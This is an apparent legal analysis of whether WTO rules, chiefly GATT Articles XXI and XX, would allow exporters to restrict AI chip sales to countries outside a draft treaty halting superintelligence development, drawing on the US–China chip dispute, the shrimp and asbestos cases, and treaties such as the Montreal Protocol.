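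A government that had to prove the traders' intentions could block very few sales, since a company buying for a hostile army would be unlikely to admit it. Ikeda therefore asks whether the government's measure aims to stop military supply. The exception covers action "relating to" such trade, and the Appellate Body has read the same words in the general exceptions as requiring "a close and genuine relationship of ends and means". A panel would first consider how likely the exporting government thought it was that the goods would reach a military, then compare that belief with the design of the measure. If the likelihood was obviously tiny, the panel could infer that the government had a different aim.

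Svetlicinii and Su propose a stricter "purpose test", under which the government must have had evidence, when it imposed the restriction, that the trade was meant to supply a military. Showing that an army could use the product would not be enough. They would apply the test twice. The government would have to show that a product has possible military applications before putting it on a control list, and that a particular shipment was probably going to a military before refusing a licence.

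The United States described a refusal of roughly this kind in 1949, when it answered Czechoslovakia's complaint. An exporter had declared some ball bearings as parts for farm machinery, but American experts concluded from their size, type and precision that they were for aircraft or other military equipment. The United States declined, however, to name the goods it considered most strategic, saying that this would harm its security. Svetlicinii and Su fear that such secrecy would defeat their test in practice, because a panel without the evidence might find it enough that a product could serve a military. The Hong Kong panel refused to let secrecy replace proof, which makes that outcome somewhat less likely.

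### A chip sold to a civilian cloud firm

Ikeda gives two examples of semiconductor sales that a government might block. Refusing to sell to a wholesaler that often supplies a military factory relates to military supply, but refusing to sell to a Netflix data centre only because the licensing officer hates Netflix does not. Many cloud firms fall between these cases, because an army may be one customer among thousands.

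The exception's text doesn't settle how to treat cloud firms that rent out chips. Japan could turn Australian ore into weapons, but a rented chip never leaves the data centre, and the army receives only a service. On a narrow reading, the chip sale supplies only the cloud firm. On a broad reading, a firm that buys chips partly to serve an army is trading in goods indirectly to supply that army. The broad reading seems right if the firm already has a military contract that needs the chips, but it is much weaker if the firm merely might win one someday.

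The term "military establishment" probably covers more than troops. As Svetlicinii and Su point out, the United States created a "National Military Establishment" in 1947 that included a munitions board and a research and development board. An exporter could therefore treat a defence laboratory as military even if it had no soldiers. Czechoslovakia warned in 1949 against counting everything that added to a country's "war potential" as military, since that would eventually cover the whole nation. GATT's members rejected its complaint without defining the limit.

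Ikeda adds two considerations that are not in the text of the exception. First, a government may control highly sensitive goods, perhaps including high-level supercomputers, even when they are unlikely to reach an army, because they would drastically change the military balance if they did. Second, a panel should ask whether the exporting country is involved in any military tension. The first consideration would help an exporter of AI chips, and the second would help a buyer in a friendly country.

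| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whose purpose counts? | The buyer's and the seller's | The exporting government's belief about the sale is enough |
| How far does "indirectly" reach? | To goods that end up with armed forces, including as parts or materials | Also to goods that provide services to armed forces |
| May a government refuse chips to a civilian cloud firm? | Only with evidence that the chips are for a military customer | Yes, if a military could rent them |
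| May it ban civilian sales to a whole country? | No | Yes, if the chips are sensitive enough |

The 1947 record supports a position between these readings. The American delegate left the judgment about a sale largely to the exporting government, but he rejected wording that would let a government restrict almost anything. Ikeda's approach is consistent with both statements because it accepts the government's honest assessment and checks whether the measure fits it.

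### China's complaint against American chip controls

A case that could test these readings has been before the WTO since December 2022. On 7 October of that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that licenses exports, released new controls on trade with China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes them as covering advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and work on supercomputers. They also reached some goods made outside the United States with American technology and restricted Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make chips.

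China requested consultations on 12 December in WTO dispute DS615. According to Jaffe, China argued that the licensing rules denied it advantages that other WTO members received, contrary to Article I, and restricted exports, contrary to Article XI. It also complained that the United States had told some chip companies about the licensing requirements before publishing them and administered the rules unfairly. Further claims concerned investment, patents and services.

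China argued more broadly that the United States was restricting civilian goods to "preserve its technology edge". It said that the American control list covered about 2,800 items, some 1,000 more than international arrangements did, and quoted an American statute that makes leadership in science and manufacturing an aim of export policy. China later pointed out in an addition to its complaint that American officials now presumed approval of some export licences for other countries. The draft halt agreement makes the same kind of distinction between parties and outsiders.

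The United States agreed to consultations, but replied in January 2023 that national security questions are "political matters not susceptible to review" at the WTO. Russia and Taiwan asked to join. The United States admitted Taiwan but refused Russia, citing the invasion of Ukraine. In its letter to Taiwan, USTR noted that Taiwanese companies had 26 per cent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021.

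China could have asked for a panel as early as February 2023. Instead it expanded its complaint, most recently in January 2025, and Jaffe reports that the case had still not gone to a panel three years after China first filed it. China may have reason to avoid a ruling, because a narrow interpretation of the security exception would make its own export ban harder to defend, as well as the US chip controls. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to those controls, though it later eased some of these restrictions.

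Scholars disagree about how the case would end. Jaffe thinks the success of an American defence under Article XXI is somewhere between likely and a close call. He relies partly on a news report that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls, which he thinks would probably bring even bans on commercial chips within the clause. Svetlicinii and Su, of the University of Macau, share some of China's concerns. They consider the clause outdated and open to abuse, and would not let it cover controls meant to protect human rights unless the military itself was using the goods to violate them. This limit matters because American officials cited both the repression of human rights and China's military modernisation as reasons for the controls.

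The news report only partly supports Jaffe. Chips smuggled to an army show that diversion is a real risk, which justifies careful licensing, but they do not show that most buyers in China are supplying an army. China's policy of combining civilian and military industry is stronger evidence for the American position. Svetlicinii and Su describe official documents from 2017 that encourage private companies to supply the People's Liberation Army directly. Under Ikeda's approach, that policy would make it reasonable to suspect a much larger group of civilian buyers.

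### Controls by headquarters and the remote-access rule

American controls have changed a good deal since China complained. Under guidance of 31 May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) summarises, an exporter needs a licence to sell advanced computing goods to any company headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5 is the American list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement dates from 2023 and applies even if the company will receive the chips elsewhere.

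On 16 November 2026 the Bureau extended its controls to rented computing power. Since 2009 it had held that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not an export, so a Chinese company could use chips abroad that it could not have bought. The law firm Wiley explains the change in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that will provide a large volume of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or the rated output of about 760 H100s. The interim rule takes effect on publication in the official register, but some companies have 90 days to comply, and the public has 60 days to comment.

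The same rule formally repealed the January 2025 caps on chip sales, which Washington had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce.

These controls depend on a company's nationality, so they go beyond a condition based only on military use. The arms-embargo list connects them in part to military supply, and China's policy towards private companies strengthens that connection. A panel might accept the headquarters test for China as a rough way of identifying risky buyers. The United States could not easily make the same argument about companies from a country whose military raises no security concerns.

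### The terms for selling chips to China

The United States relaxed some controls while tightening others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, ended the presumption of denial for certain exports to China. Officials now review applications case by case for Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100, and for chips of similar or lower performance.

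The seller may ship no more of a product to China and Macau than half the quantity it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must show that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised users. The ban on military end uses still applies.

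Some of these conditions fit the military-supply clause well. For example, screening a data centre's customers helps keep an army from renting the chips. The volume limit has a different purpose. The Bureau says the conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, and refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority". A government may regard that as an essential security interest, but heading (ii) covers military supply, not technological rivalry. China would quote this explanation to support the argument it has made since 2022.

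A Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s in a data centre in China, but a presumption of denial still applies if it wants the same chips for a data centre in a third country. This difference is hard to explain on military grounds, because the Chinese army would presumably find it at least as easy to use the chips in China.

The government's share of chip sales to China may create a further legal problem. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the value of H200 sales to China. In January 2026 he imposed a 25 per cent import duty on such chips, which are made in Taiwan and enter the United States for testing before going on to China. Article VIII of the GATT limits export fees to the approximate cost of the service provided, so a charge for the licence itself would be difficult to justify. An import duty avoids Article VIII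 but must stay within the limits that the United States has promised on chip tariffs.

### What a price does to a security justification

Nvidia's payment of the duty does not reduce the military risk, since the chip is just as useful to an army afterward. China could argue that if the United States allows the sales in return for payment, its restriction was never about military supply. The transit panel's warning against relabelling trade interests as security interests would support that argument.

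The United States could answer that it decided which chips were safe enough to sell before it taxed the sales. It still bars sales of more powerful chips and sales to military buyers. Article XXI lets a member restrict trade when it considers this necessary, but does not require it to restrict everything it lawfully could. A government may also conclude that selling older chips serves its security by keeping foreign companies dependent on its technology. This answer is reasonable unless payment persuades officials to approve a buyer they would otherwise have refused as a military risk.

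Trading a control for another government's concessions raises a similar difficulty. In September 2025 the United States extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least 50 per cent owned by those companies. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the extension for a year. Jaffe reports that China agreed in return to reduce its export controls on critical minerals. Any subsidiary that had been buying for the Chinese army could presumably continue during that year. But critical minerals also go into weapons, so the United States could say that it gave up one form of protection for a more valuable one. A purely commercial concession, such as a discount on soybeans, would have been harder to defend in this way.

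Taiwan's export controls have become part of a trade bargain too. In *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, Yee (2026) describes an agreement that the United States and Taiwan signed in February 2026. The United States agreed to cut its additional tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent in return for lower Taiwanese trade barriers and a pledge by Taiwanese companies to invest at least $250 billion. The agreement also contains provisions on aligning export controls, and Yee asks what "alignment" requires of Taiwan. This matters in practice because TSMC once made chips that ended up with Huawei, the Chinese technology company. In August 2026 the chair of a House committee on China was still pressing the Bureau to confirm that a rule it had adopted after that diversion remained in force.

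Article XXI protects a member's action to defend "its essential security interests", so each exporter in a halt coalition would need its own security reasons for refusing a sale. It could not rely only on its partners' reasons or its promise to them. If Taiwan refused Country Z's order because it had promised to follow American controls, Country Z would ask what Taiwanese security interest was at stake. Taiwan has an obvious answer for chips that might reach the Chinese army, but it would have a much less obvious one for chips going to a hospital in Country Z, especially if it had accepted the duty to refuse in exchange for lower tariffs.

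### Military supply and Country Z's order

Heading (ii) fits a military-use condition almost exactly. If an exporter reviews Country Z's order, finds that the buyer is an army contractor and refuses, it has restricted trade that indirectly supplies a military establishment. The text does not require the army to be hostile, though under Ikeda's approach a refusal would be easier to defend amid some military tension. But the order as it stands is civilian, so the exporter would have no ground for refusing it.

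A safeguards condition could also fall under the exception, depending on what the inspectors look for. Ikeda argues that a government needs less evidence to inspect a trade than to ban it, because the inspection is how it learns whether the goods are going to a military. Monitoring that identified a data centre's customers would serve that purpose. But the monitoring in the draft agreement is mainly designed to detect prohibited training runs, which a civilian company could start without any military connection. If Country Z refused such inspections, the exporting country would have to explain how they related to military supply. Adding a check for military users could solve most of this problem.

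A membership condition is a ban with no review of end use. Ikeda accepts that such bans can be lawful for goods with a strong military connection, such as a commercial chip used in missile guidance, but not for cotton. A wider ban stops more innocent trade, which makes it harder to believe that military supply was the target. The coalition would refuse chips to every hospital, bank and university in every country outside the treaty, including countries with small armies and no AI programme. Heading (ii) would cover this only if all civilian computing in an outsider's territory counted as military supply, which comes very close to the "war potential" that Czechoslovakia warned about.

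| Condition | Connection with military supply | Would heading (ii) cover the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Military-use condition | Stops sales that are likely to reach armed forces | Very likely; high confidence |
| Safeguards condition, with checks for military users | Finds out whether armed forces are using the chips | Likely; medium confidence |
| Safeguards condition, with checks only for large training runs | Reveals military use only by accident | Uncertain; low confidence |
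| Membership condition | Stops all sales, whoever the user is | Unlikely; medium confidence |

The exporter's best argument for a membership condition would be that a superintelligence would be a decisive military asset. Any government could take over a civilian data centre in a crisis, and an army that gained control of a superintelligence might overturn the balance of power at once. Ikeda's point about very sensitive goods supports this argument, since the size of the harm if Country Z's chips reached an army might matter more than the small chance that they would.

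Military supply is only part of the danger that the halt is meant to prevent. The drafters fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, including the army that built it. A civilian laboratory could cause that disaster without supplying anything to a military. And if Country Z let inspectors see what its chips were running, the inspectors would probably notice an attempted military training run. The exporter would then have little basis for invoking military supply.

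## The general exceptions and treaties that restrict trade with outsiders

Article XX excuses measures that serve any of ten listed purposes, including protecting human life, even in peacetime and against friendly countries. An exporter on good terms with Country Z could therefore invoke it even though Country Z's hospitals supply no army and the exporter would struggle to show an emergency. But the exporter would lose most of the deference that the security exception, Article XXI, offers. Article XXI protects what a member "considers necessary", whereas under the text of Article XX, reproduced in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, a panel decides whether a measure is "necessary to protect" life.

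The defence has three steps, and the exporter must succeed at each. First, the refusal must serve a listed purpose. Second, it must be necessary for that purpose, which involves comparing it with less restrictive alternatives. Third, it must satisfy the article's opening clause, known as the chapeau, which forbids applying a measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or to a disguised restriction on trade.

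Few governments have managed all three steps. Rangel (2022), in *WTO General Exceptions*, counted 48 attempts to use Article XX and its counterpart for services, of which two succeeded. The count comes from Public Citizen, an American consumer group critical of the WTO. It understates how useful the exceptions are, because a government that fails at the last step can sometimes keep its measure by applying it differently, as the United States did in a dispute over shrimp.

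### Human life and public morals

The exporter would rely mainly on paragraph (b), which covers measures to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Preventing an AI system from killing people clearly fits that description. Country Z would answer that no superintelligence exists and that the danger is only theoretical.

The exporter's best precedent is the asbestos case. France banned asbestos in 1997, Canada complained, and the Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001. It called the preservation of human life "vital and important in the highest degree", and held that a government may in good faith follow a respected minority of scientists. That would help an exporter citing a danger that experts disagree about. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.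 But asbestos had already killed many people, and doctors knew how. A chip exporter would have to explain how a training run could lead to deaths, and documented failures to control AI systems would be better evidence for this than a survey.

Paragraph (a), on public morals, requires less scientific evidence. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the European Union's ban on seal products was necessary to protect public morals, because Europeans were concerned about the suffering of hunted seals. An exporting country could similarly argue that its citizens think it wrong to sell chips for building something that might kill everyone.

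A government that invokes public morals would have to explain how refusing to sell particular goods serves its moral aim. In 2020 a panel rejected an American claim that tariffs on Chinese products protected public morals against the theft of technology, because the United States had not explained how taxing those particular products served that aim. The United States appealed, so WTO members never adopted the report, but the same question would arise over chips. Citizens might well object to supplying a reckless laboratory, but it is harder to see why they would object to supplying a hospital that inspectors visit every month.

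### Dangers that arise abroad

The conduct that worries the exporter would take place in Country Z, and governments have long disputed whether Article XX covers conduct abroad. *Trade Commitments, Legitimate Regulation, and Extraterritoriality* (Vidigal and Donoghue, 2025) traces how tribunals' answers have changed. In the early 1990s the United States banned tuna from countries whose fishing fleets killed too many dolphins. A GATT panel ruled against the ban in 1991, reasoning that otherwise each government could dictate conservation policies to all the others. In 1994 a second panel conceded that Article XX sometimes covers things outside a country's territory, since one paragraph allows restrictions on goods made by prisoners in other countries. But it still condemned trade measures designed to force other countries to change their policies.

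Under the 1994 panel's reasoning, a membership condition would fail immediately. The WTO's Appellate Body abandoned that approach four years later in *US – Shrimp*, where it declined to decide whether Article XX has a territorial limit. It found a "sufficient nexus" between the sea turtles and the United States because the turtles migrate and all five species in the case occurred in American waters. It left the question open again in the seals case (IELP Blog post, 2014). The European Union had argued in that case that the text contains no such limit. In its submission, quoted in *Extraterritoriality in the Seal Products Dispute* (2013), it also argued that the moral harm arose within the EU, where people bought and sold the products.

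A more recent dispute is a closer parallel to AI. The European Union limited how far biofuels from food crops could count towards its renewable energy targets, because growing fuel crops can push other farming into forests and release carbon. The EU classified palm oil as high-risk and required its use to be phased out (Shimizu 2026, *EU – Palm Oil*). Much of the land clearance would happen in other countries. *Biofuelling up*, an article on the disputes that followed, argues that the panels used international climate law to establish a sufficient nexus with the EU.

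A country that exports chips would have an even simpler argument. If a superintelligence built in Country Z would threaten people everywhere, the exporting country is protecting its own population by regulating shipments that leave its own territory. The argument weakens if the harm would stay in Country Z, for example if a badly designed medical system endangered patients there.

Vidigal and Donoghue question whether this permissive approach will last. European rules on deforestation and carbon emissions have angered developing countries, which must pay for elaborate checks on how they produce their exports. Vidigal and Donoghue consider possible limits based on territory and on a principle against coercion. A territorial limit should do little harm to a halt treaty, because the exporter's own people are in danger. A principle against coercion could do a great deal of harm, because Country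 Z would describe the threat to withhold chips as pressure on a sovereign decision.

### Necessity and less restrictive alternatives

Protecting life counts heavily when a panel weighs a measure's purpose against how much it restricts trade. The harder part of the necessity test is the comparison with alternatives. Country Z would propose a less restrictive measure, and the exporter would have to show that it was not reasonably available or would give less protection than the exporter had chosen. The panel may not require the exporter to accept more risk. For example, France did not have to adopt Canada's proposal for "controlled use" of asbestos, because it would have left some of the risk that France had decided to eliminate.

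The draft agreement sets a cautious level of protection. Scher and colleagues explain that nobody knows how much computing it takes to reach particularly dangerous capabilities, so they put the prohibited threshold below the scale of some models already in public use. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times the permitted maximum. Country Z could ask how refusing it chips protects anyone from models that are already on the internet. The exporter could answer that algorithms improve, so the same amount of computing will produce a more capable model in later years. A panel would probably accept this argument if the exporter obeyed the same limit at home.

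The obvious alternative to a membership condition is monitoring. To reject it, an exporter would need to identify a protection that membership provides and monitoring does not. The exporter could hardly argue that monitoring, like the controlled use of asbestos, leaves too much risk. France banned asbestos at home as well, whereas the parties to a halt treaty would continue to use AI chips, including in hospitals, under the same kind of monitoring that Country Z offered to accept.

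A coalition might also argue that refusing to sell chips to non-members contributes to safety by bringing more states into the treaty. The dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres gives this argument some support. Retreaded tyres wear out sooner than new ones and add to the piles of waste in which disease-carrying mosquitoes breed. In 2007 the Appellate Body accepted that a measure may be necessary as part of a broader strategy, even if its effects take time and cannot be measured in advance. A coalition could therefore rely on careful reasoning about how many states would join. It would still have to explain why giving non-members monitored access to chips, which also rewards cooperation, would not achieve the same protection.

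### Testing the controls on ordinary chips

The draft's restriction on other advanced chips, such as phone and laptop processors, would be difficult to justify as necessary, because large training runs need chips that exchange data very quickly, and thousands of phones linked together would spend most of their time waiting for data. The exporter's case has some basis in raw computing speed. A good phone's graphics processor performs roughly 2 trillion operations a second and an H100 about 1,000 trillion, so around 8,000 phones could match the 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored sites.

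Even if someone overcame that problem, the danger would come from collecting thousands of processors in one place. An exporting country could ask for reports of unusually large orders of bare processors, or require a licence only above a certain amount of computing power. Neither measure would affect ordinary trade in phones, cars and washing machines. Requiring permission for every shipment therefore restricts a great deal of trade for very little additional protection.

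Country Z would also point out that Article VI doesn't restrict trade in the same chips between parties. It would argue that if a party may buy a million laptop processors without authorisation, the processors themselves can't be the danger. The exporter could reply that inspectors may enter suspected sites in a party state within 24 hours, so a secret cluster there would be easier to find. That distinction is reasonable as long as Country Z refuses such visits. If it agreed to them, restricting its access to ordinary chips would serve almost no safety purpose.

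A licence requirement for chipmaking equipment would have a much better chance, because a factory producing phone processors today might make AI chips later.

### The shrimp ban that failed and the one that passed

*US – Shrimp* is the most important Article XX dispute for a halt treaty, because the United States made access to its market depend on other governments' policies. Trawlers that catch shrimp can drown sea turtles in their nets. In 1987 the United States issued rules requiring its own trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape, or in some cases to tow their nets for shorter periods. Section 609, a 1989 law, banned shrimp imports from countries that the State Department had not certified as protecting turtles, with exceptions for harvesting that did not harm them. Trager and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AI, in which an organisation would certify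 whole countries.

The United States at first applied the ban to 14 countries around the Caribbean and western Atlantic. An American court then ordered the government to extend it worldwide by May 1996. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

The first panel held that if members could make market access depend on an exporting country's policies, conflicting demands would multiply until the trading system broke down. The Appellate Body reversed this in October 1998, saying that such conditions "may, to some degree, be a common aspect" of the measures that Article XX allows, and that ruling them out in advance would make most of the exceptions useless. A chip exporter would cite this passage first, because it means that linking trade to another state's AI policy is not unlawful in itself.

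The Appellate Body also accepted the law's purpose and general design under paragraph (g), on conserving exhaustible natural resources, which covers a measure that "relates to" conservation even if it isn't necessary for it. It noted that the law exempted farmed shrimp and shrimp from waters without turtles, so the ban applied roughly where shrimp fishing endangered turtles.

The United States lost on the opening clause because of how it applied the law. Its officials certified a country only if its trawling programme was essentially the same as the American one, and ignored other steps the government had taken to protect turtles. They also turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when the trawlers had used the required devices. The Appellate Body found this "difficult to reconcile" with the aim of saving turtles, and inferred that the United States was more concerned with getting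 other governments to adopt its regulatory system.

The United States also treated its trading partners unequally. It negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas, but made no serious attempt to negotiate one with the four complainants before imposing the ban. The first 14 countries had three years to introduce the devices and received more technical help, while the others had four months. India estimated that it alone had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The State Department gave applicants no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal, and a rejected country found out only by its absence from a published list.

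The United States kept the law and the import ban but issued new guidelines in July 1999. A country could now be certified without using the devices if it showed that another programme protected turtles about as well. Officials had to consider local fishing conditions, explain a provisional refusal and suggest how the country could address it. American diplomats also began negotiations in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia, which produced a memorandum on turtle conservation in July 2000.

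Malaysia went back to the WTO, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could restrict trade, and that a standard chosen by one country was unlawful, however flexible. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp* (2001) rejected both arguments. Requiring a concluded agreement would have given any negotiating partner a veto over the American measure. The Appellate Body also saw "an important difference" between demanding essentially the same programme and accepting one comparable in effectiveness, because the second lets a government choose a method that suits its own conditions. The ban could therefore continue, provided that the United States kept making serious efforts to reach an agreement.

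Malaysia objected that the guidelines did not mention its situation, in which fish trawlers, not shrimp trawlers, caught turtles. The Appellate Body replied that a flexible rule need not anticipate every country's circumstances. Malaysia had not applied for certification, so nobody could know whether officials would have ignored its situation.

### From turtles to chips

A safeguards condition closely resembles the revised shrimp rules. The exporter would specify a result, such as reliable evidence that nobody is using the chips for a prohibited training run, and accept any method that achieves it. One country might admit resident inspectors, while another might prefer remote measurements and surprise visits. To comply with the ruling, the exporter would have to assess proposals it had not thought of, even if the coalition's own members all used the same system.

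A membership condition has the same fault that the Appellate Body found revealing in 1998. A monitored data centre in Country Z is in much the same position as shrimp caught with the right device in the waters of an uncertified country. The exporting country would refuse a sale that met its safety standard because the buyer's government had not joined the treaty.

The coalition would have a better record on negotiation than the United States, because it could show that it had invited every country to join, discussed the text with them and based its rules on an agreement among many governments. The Appellate Body has said it strongly prefers this approach to global problems. Country Z also could not block the halt by refusing to sign, for the same reason that Malaysia had no veto. But the 2001 ruling treated negotiation and flexibility separately, and the United States had to satisfy the Appellate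 Body on both. Years of sincere talks would therefore not justify rejecting an outsider whose own safeguards worked equally well.

The coalition might argue that no alternative to membership is as effective. That argument depends on what the treaty requires of its parties and whether an outsider could do the same.

| What the draft requires of a party | Could an outsider match it? |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI chips in declared sites | Yes, by an agreement with the coalition |
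| A ban on research into much more efficient training methods | Yes, by passing a law and letting inspectors check that it is enforced |
| Access to suspected sites within 24 hours | Yes, by the same agreement |
| No transfer of AI chips to countries outside the scheme | Yes, through its own export controls |
| Acceptance of later amendments | Only partly; it could agree that supplies would stop if it rejected one |

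Suppose Country Z offers to let inspectors monitor its chips but accepts none of the other duties. The exporting state could point out that Country Z has not accepted the research ban, but it would have to show that the ban added protection and that its own laboratories obeyed it. A panel might accept that conditions in Country Z were not "the same" as in a party state.

If Country Z accepts everything in the first four rows, that argument largely disappears. Only the duty to accept future amendments remains, and the exporter could stop deliveries whenever Country Z fell behind. Chips already delivered would stay in Country Z, as they would in the territory of a party that withdrew. The exporter might fear that other governments would ask for the same terms and nobody would sign. But a country that performs the same duties under a separate agreement poses about the same risk to life as one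 that signs.

The exporter also could not justify refusing Country Z by saying that the treaty required it. Brazil exempted its partners in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, from the tyre ban after losing a case before a Mercosur tribunal. The Appellate Body still found the discrimination unjustifiable, because obeying that ruling had nothing to do with reducing the health risks from waste tyres. The exporter would have to give a reason connected with safety.

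A measure with a sound purpose can also fail because it is poorly administered. In the palm oil dispute, the panel's report, *European Union and Certain Member States* (WTO, 2024), lists six alternatives that Malaysia proposed to the European Union's rules, including quotas and certification by public authorities. The panel found largely for the European Union, but it also found deficiencies in how the rules were prepared, published and administered, according to the Inquirer's *WTO panel rules in EU's favor in Malaysia palm oil dispute* (2024). WTO members adopted the report in April 2024. In a parallel case, Indonesia later asked to retaliate against European trade worth between $2.8 billion and $5.6 billion a year, saying that the European Union had missed its deadline to comply, according to the World Trade Scanner.

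A halt coalition would be open to challenge on this point because the draft gives no criteria for overcoming its presumption of denial. Before refusing Country Z, an exporting country should publish the standard and hear Country Z's case. If it refuses, it should give written reasons and offer an appeal to someone other than the official who refused. It should also give outsiders as much time to install monitoring as it gives its treaty partners.

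### Treaties that already restrict trade with outsiders

Defenders of a membership condition can point to several treaties that treat non-parties worse than parties, but most of these treaties let non-parties trade if they meet the treaty's standard.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, is the closest environmental precedent. Under Article 4, parties must ban imports of these substances from non-parties and exports to them, and must restrict imports of certain products that contain them. The negotiators wanted to stop producers from moving to countries outside the treaty and to encourage those countries to join. A halt coalition would have the same aims. During the negotiations, an official from the GATT secretariat advised that Article XX could cover such restrictions, but said this was for GATT's members to judge.

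Unlike the halt draft, Article 4(8) of the protocol lets parties trade with a non-party that meets the protocol's requirements without signing it. The parties' annual meeting must determine that the country is in full compliance with the protocol's controls and has submitted data to show it. Full compliance includes Article 4 itself, so the country must also restrict its trade with other non-parties. The test is demanding, and the parties alone decide whether a country has passed.

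The 1989 Basel Convention bars parties from trading hazardous or household waste with non-parties. Under Article 11, a party may still make a separate agreement with a non-party if its terms are no less environmentally sound than the convention's. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and it trades waste with several parties under such agreements. The United States, which would help to lead a halt coalition, therefore already benefits from the kind of arrangement that Country Z would request.

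The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives the coalition its best support. It sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, along with their closest ingredients, and parties may transfer these only to other parties, for a few purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 contains ingredients with modest commercial uses. The convention has barred parties from trading most of these with non-parties since 2000, even for peaceful purposes. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Parties may sell these to a non-party if its government certifies who will use them and for what lawful purpose, and that nobody will pass them on.

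The schedules are more permissive for chemicals with more civilian use. AI chips have enormous civilian uses, so they seem closest to Schedule 3. A coalition would answer that a superintelligence could do more harm than any nerve agent, so the severity of the danger should matter more than the volume of ordinary trade. This is a fair argument for strict certificates and inspections, but it does not explain why a certificate backed by inspectors should be given no weight.

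Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids parties to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards, but it doesn't require the buyer to be a party. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting governments, raised the standard to safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which has nuclear weapons and has never signed the treaty, after India promised to put its civilian reactors under inspection. The exception supports Country Z's argument that inspections can replace membership, but it also shows that large countries can get terms that small ones can't.

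| Treaty or guidelines | Restricted trade with outsiders | Can an outsider that meets the standard trade? |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-depleting substances and some products containing them | Yes, if the parties find it in full compliance |
| Basel Convention | Hazardous and household waste | Yes, under a separate agreement with equivalent standards |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | All transfers | No |
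| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | Most transfers | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 3 | Exports without an end-use certificate | Yes, with a certificate |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and supplier guidelines | Nuclear material and equipment without safeguards | Yes, if it accepts the safeguards |
| Draft halt agreement | AI chips, other advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Not specified |

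### What the absence of challenges proves

No WTO member has won a ruling against the trade restrictions that any of these treaties imposes on non-parties. The coalition could cite this as evidence that governments accept such restrictions, but it isn't complete proof, because few members have been in a position to complain. Every UN member state has now joined the Montreal Protocol. Egypt and Israel are WTO members outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the trade they lose in Schedule 2 chemicals may be too small to justify a complaint. India, Pakistan and Israel remain outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the respondent could answer any complaint from them by invoking the security exception for nuclear materials.

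Countries outside a treaty also have less reason to sue if they can still trade by obtaining a certificate or a separate agreement, since a dispute takes years. The lack of challenges to the Montreal Protocol is therefore better evidence for the legality of restrictions that include an exception like Article 4(8) than for those that don't.

WTO members have also expressly avoided settling whether a treaty can restrict trade with countries outside it. When they agreed in 2001 to negotiate over how trade rules relate to environmental treaties, they limited the talks to countries that were parties to the treaty concerned and added that the negotiations must not prejudice the rights of members outside it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that outsiders had already accepted losing those rights. Governments sought a formal WTO waiver for restrictions on trade in conflict diamonds.

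A ban on AI chips would probably provoke a complaint sooner than a ban on chemical ingredients. The halt treaty might start with dozens of wealthy non-parties, and chips matter to far more of their economies.

### Taiwan as a member of the WTO but not the treaty

Taiwan joined the WTO in 2002 as a separate customs territory, a status that does not depend on whether other governments recognise it as a state. Many treaties admit only states, and Beijing opposes Taiwan's participation in those that do. If the halt treaty followed that model, Taiwan could not join even if it supported every article, but it would keep its full right to complain at the WTO. The coalition could not credibly defend refusing to sell chips or Dutch lithography machines to Taiwan for not joining a treaty that excluded it. In *US – Shrimp*, the Appellate Body expected the United States to offer its trading partners similar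 opportunities to negotiate, and Taiwan would have had no such opportunity.

Taiwan faced this problem with the Montreal Protocol. It could not join, its electronics factories used ozone-depleting solvents, and its exporters had reason to fear the trade restrictions in Article 4. It adopted the protocol's controls anyway and ended the use of new chlorofluorocarbons in 1996, on the timetable for developed countries.

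A better solution would be to let Taiwan formally accept the duties. A convention on tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific allows a "fishing entity" to agree to be bound by its rules and take part in its commission, and Taiwan participates under that provision as Chinese Taipei. A halt treaty could create a similar category for separate customs territories. China accepted this arrangement for fishing but might resist it in a treaty on strategic technology.

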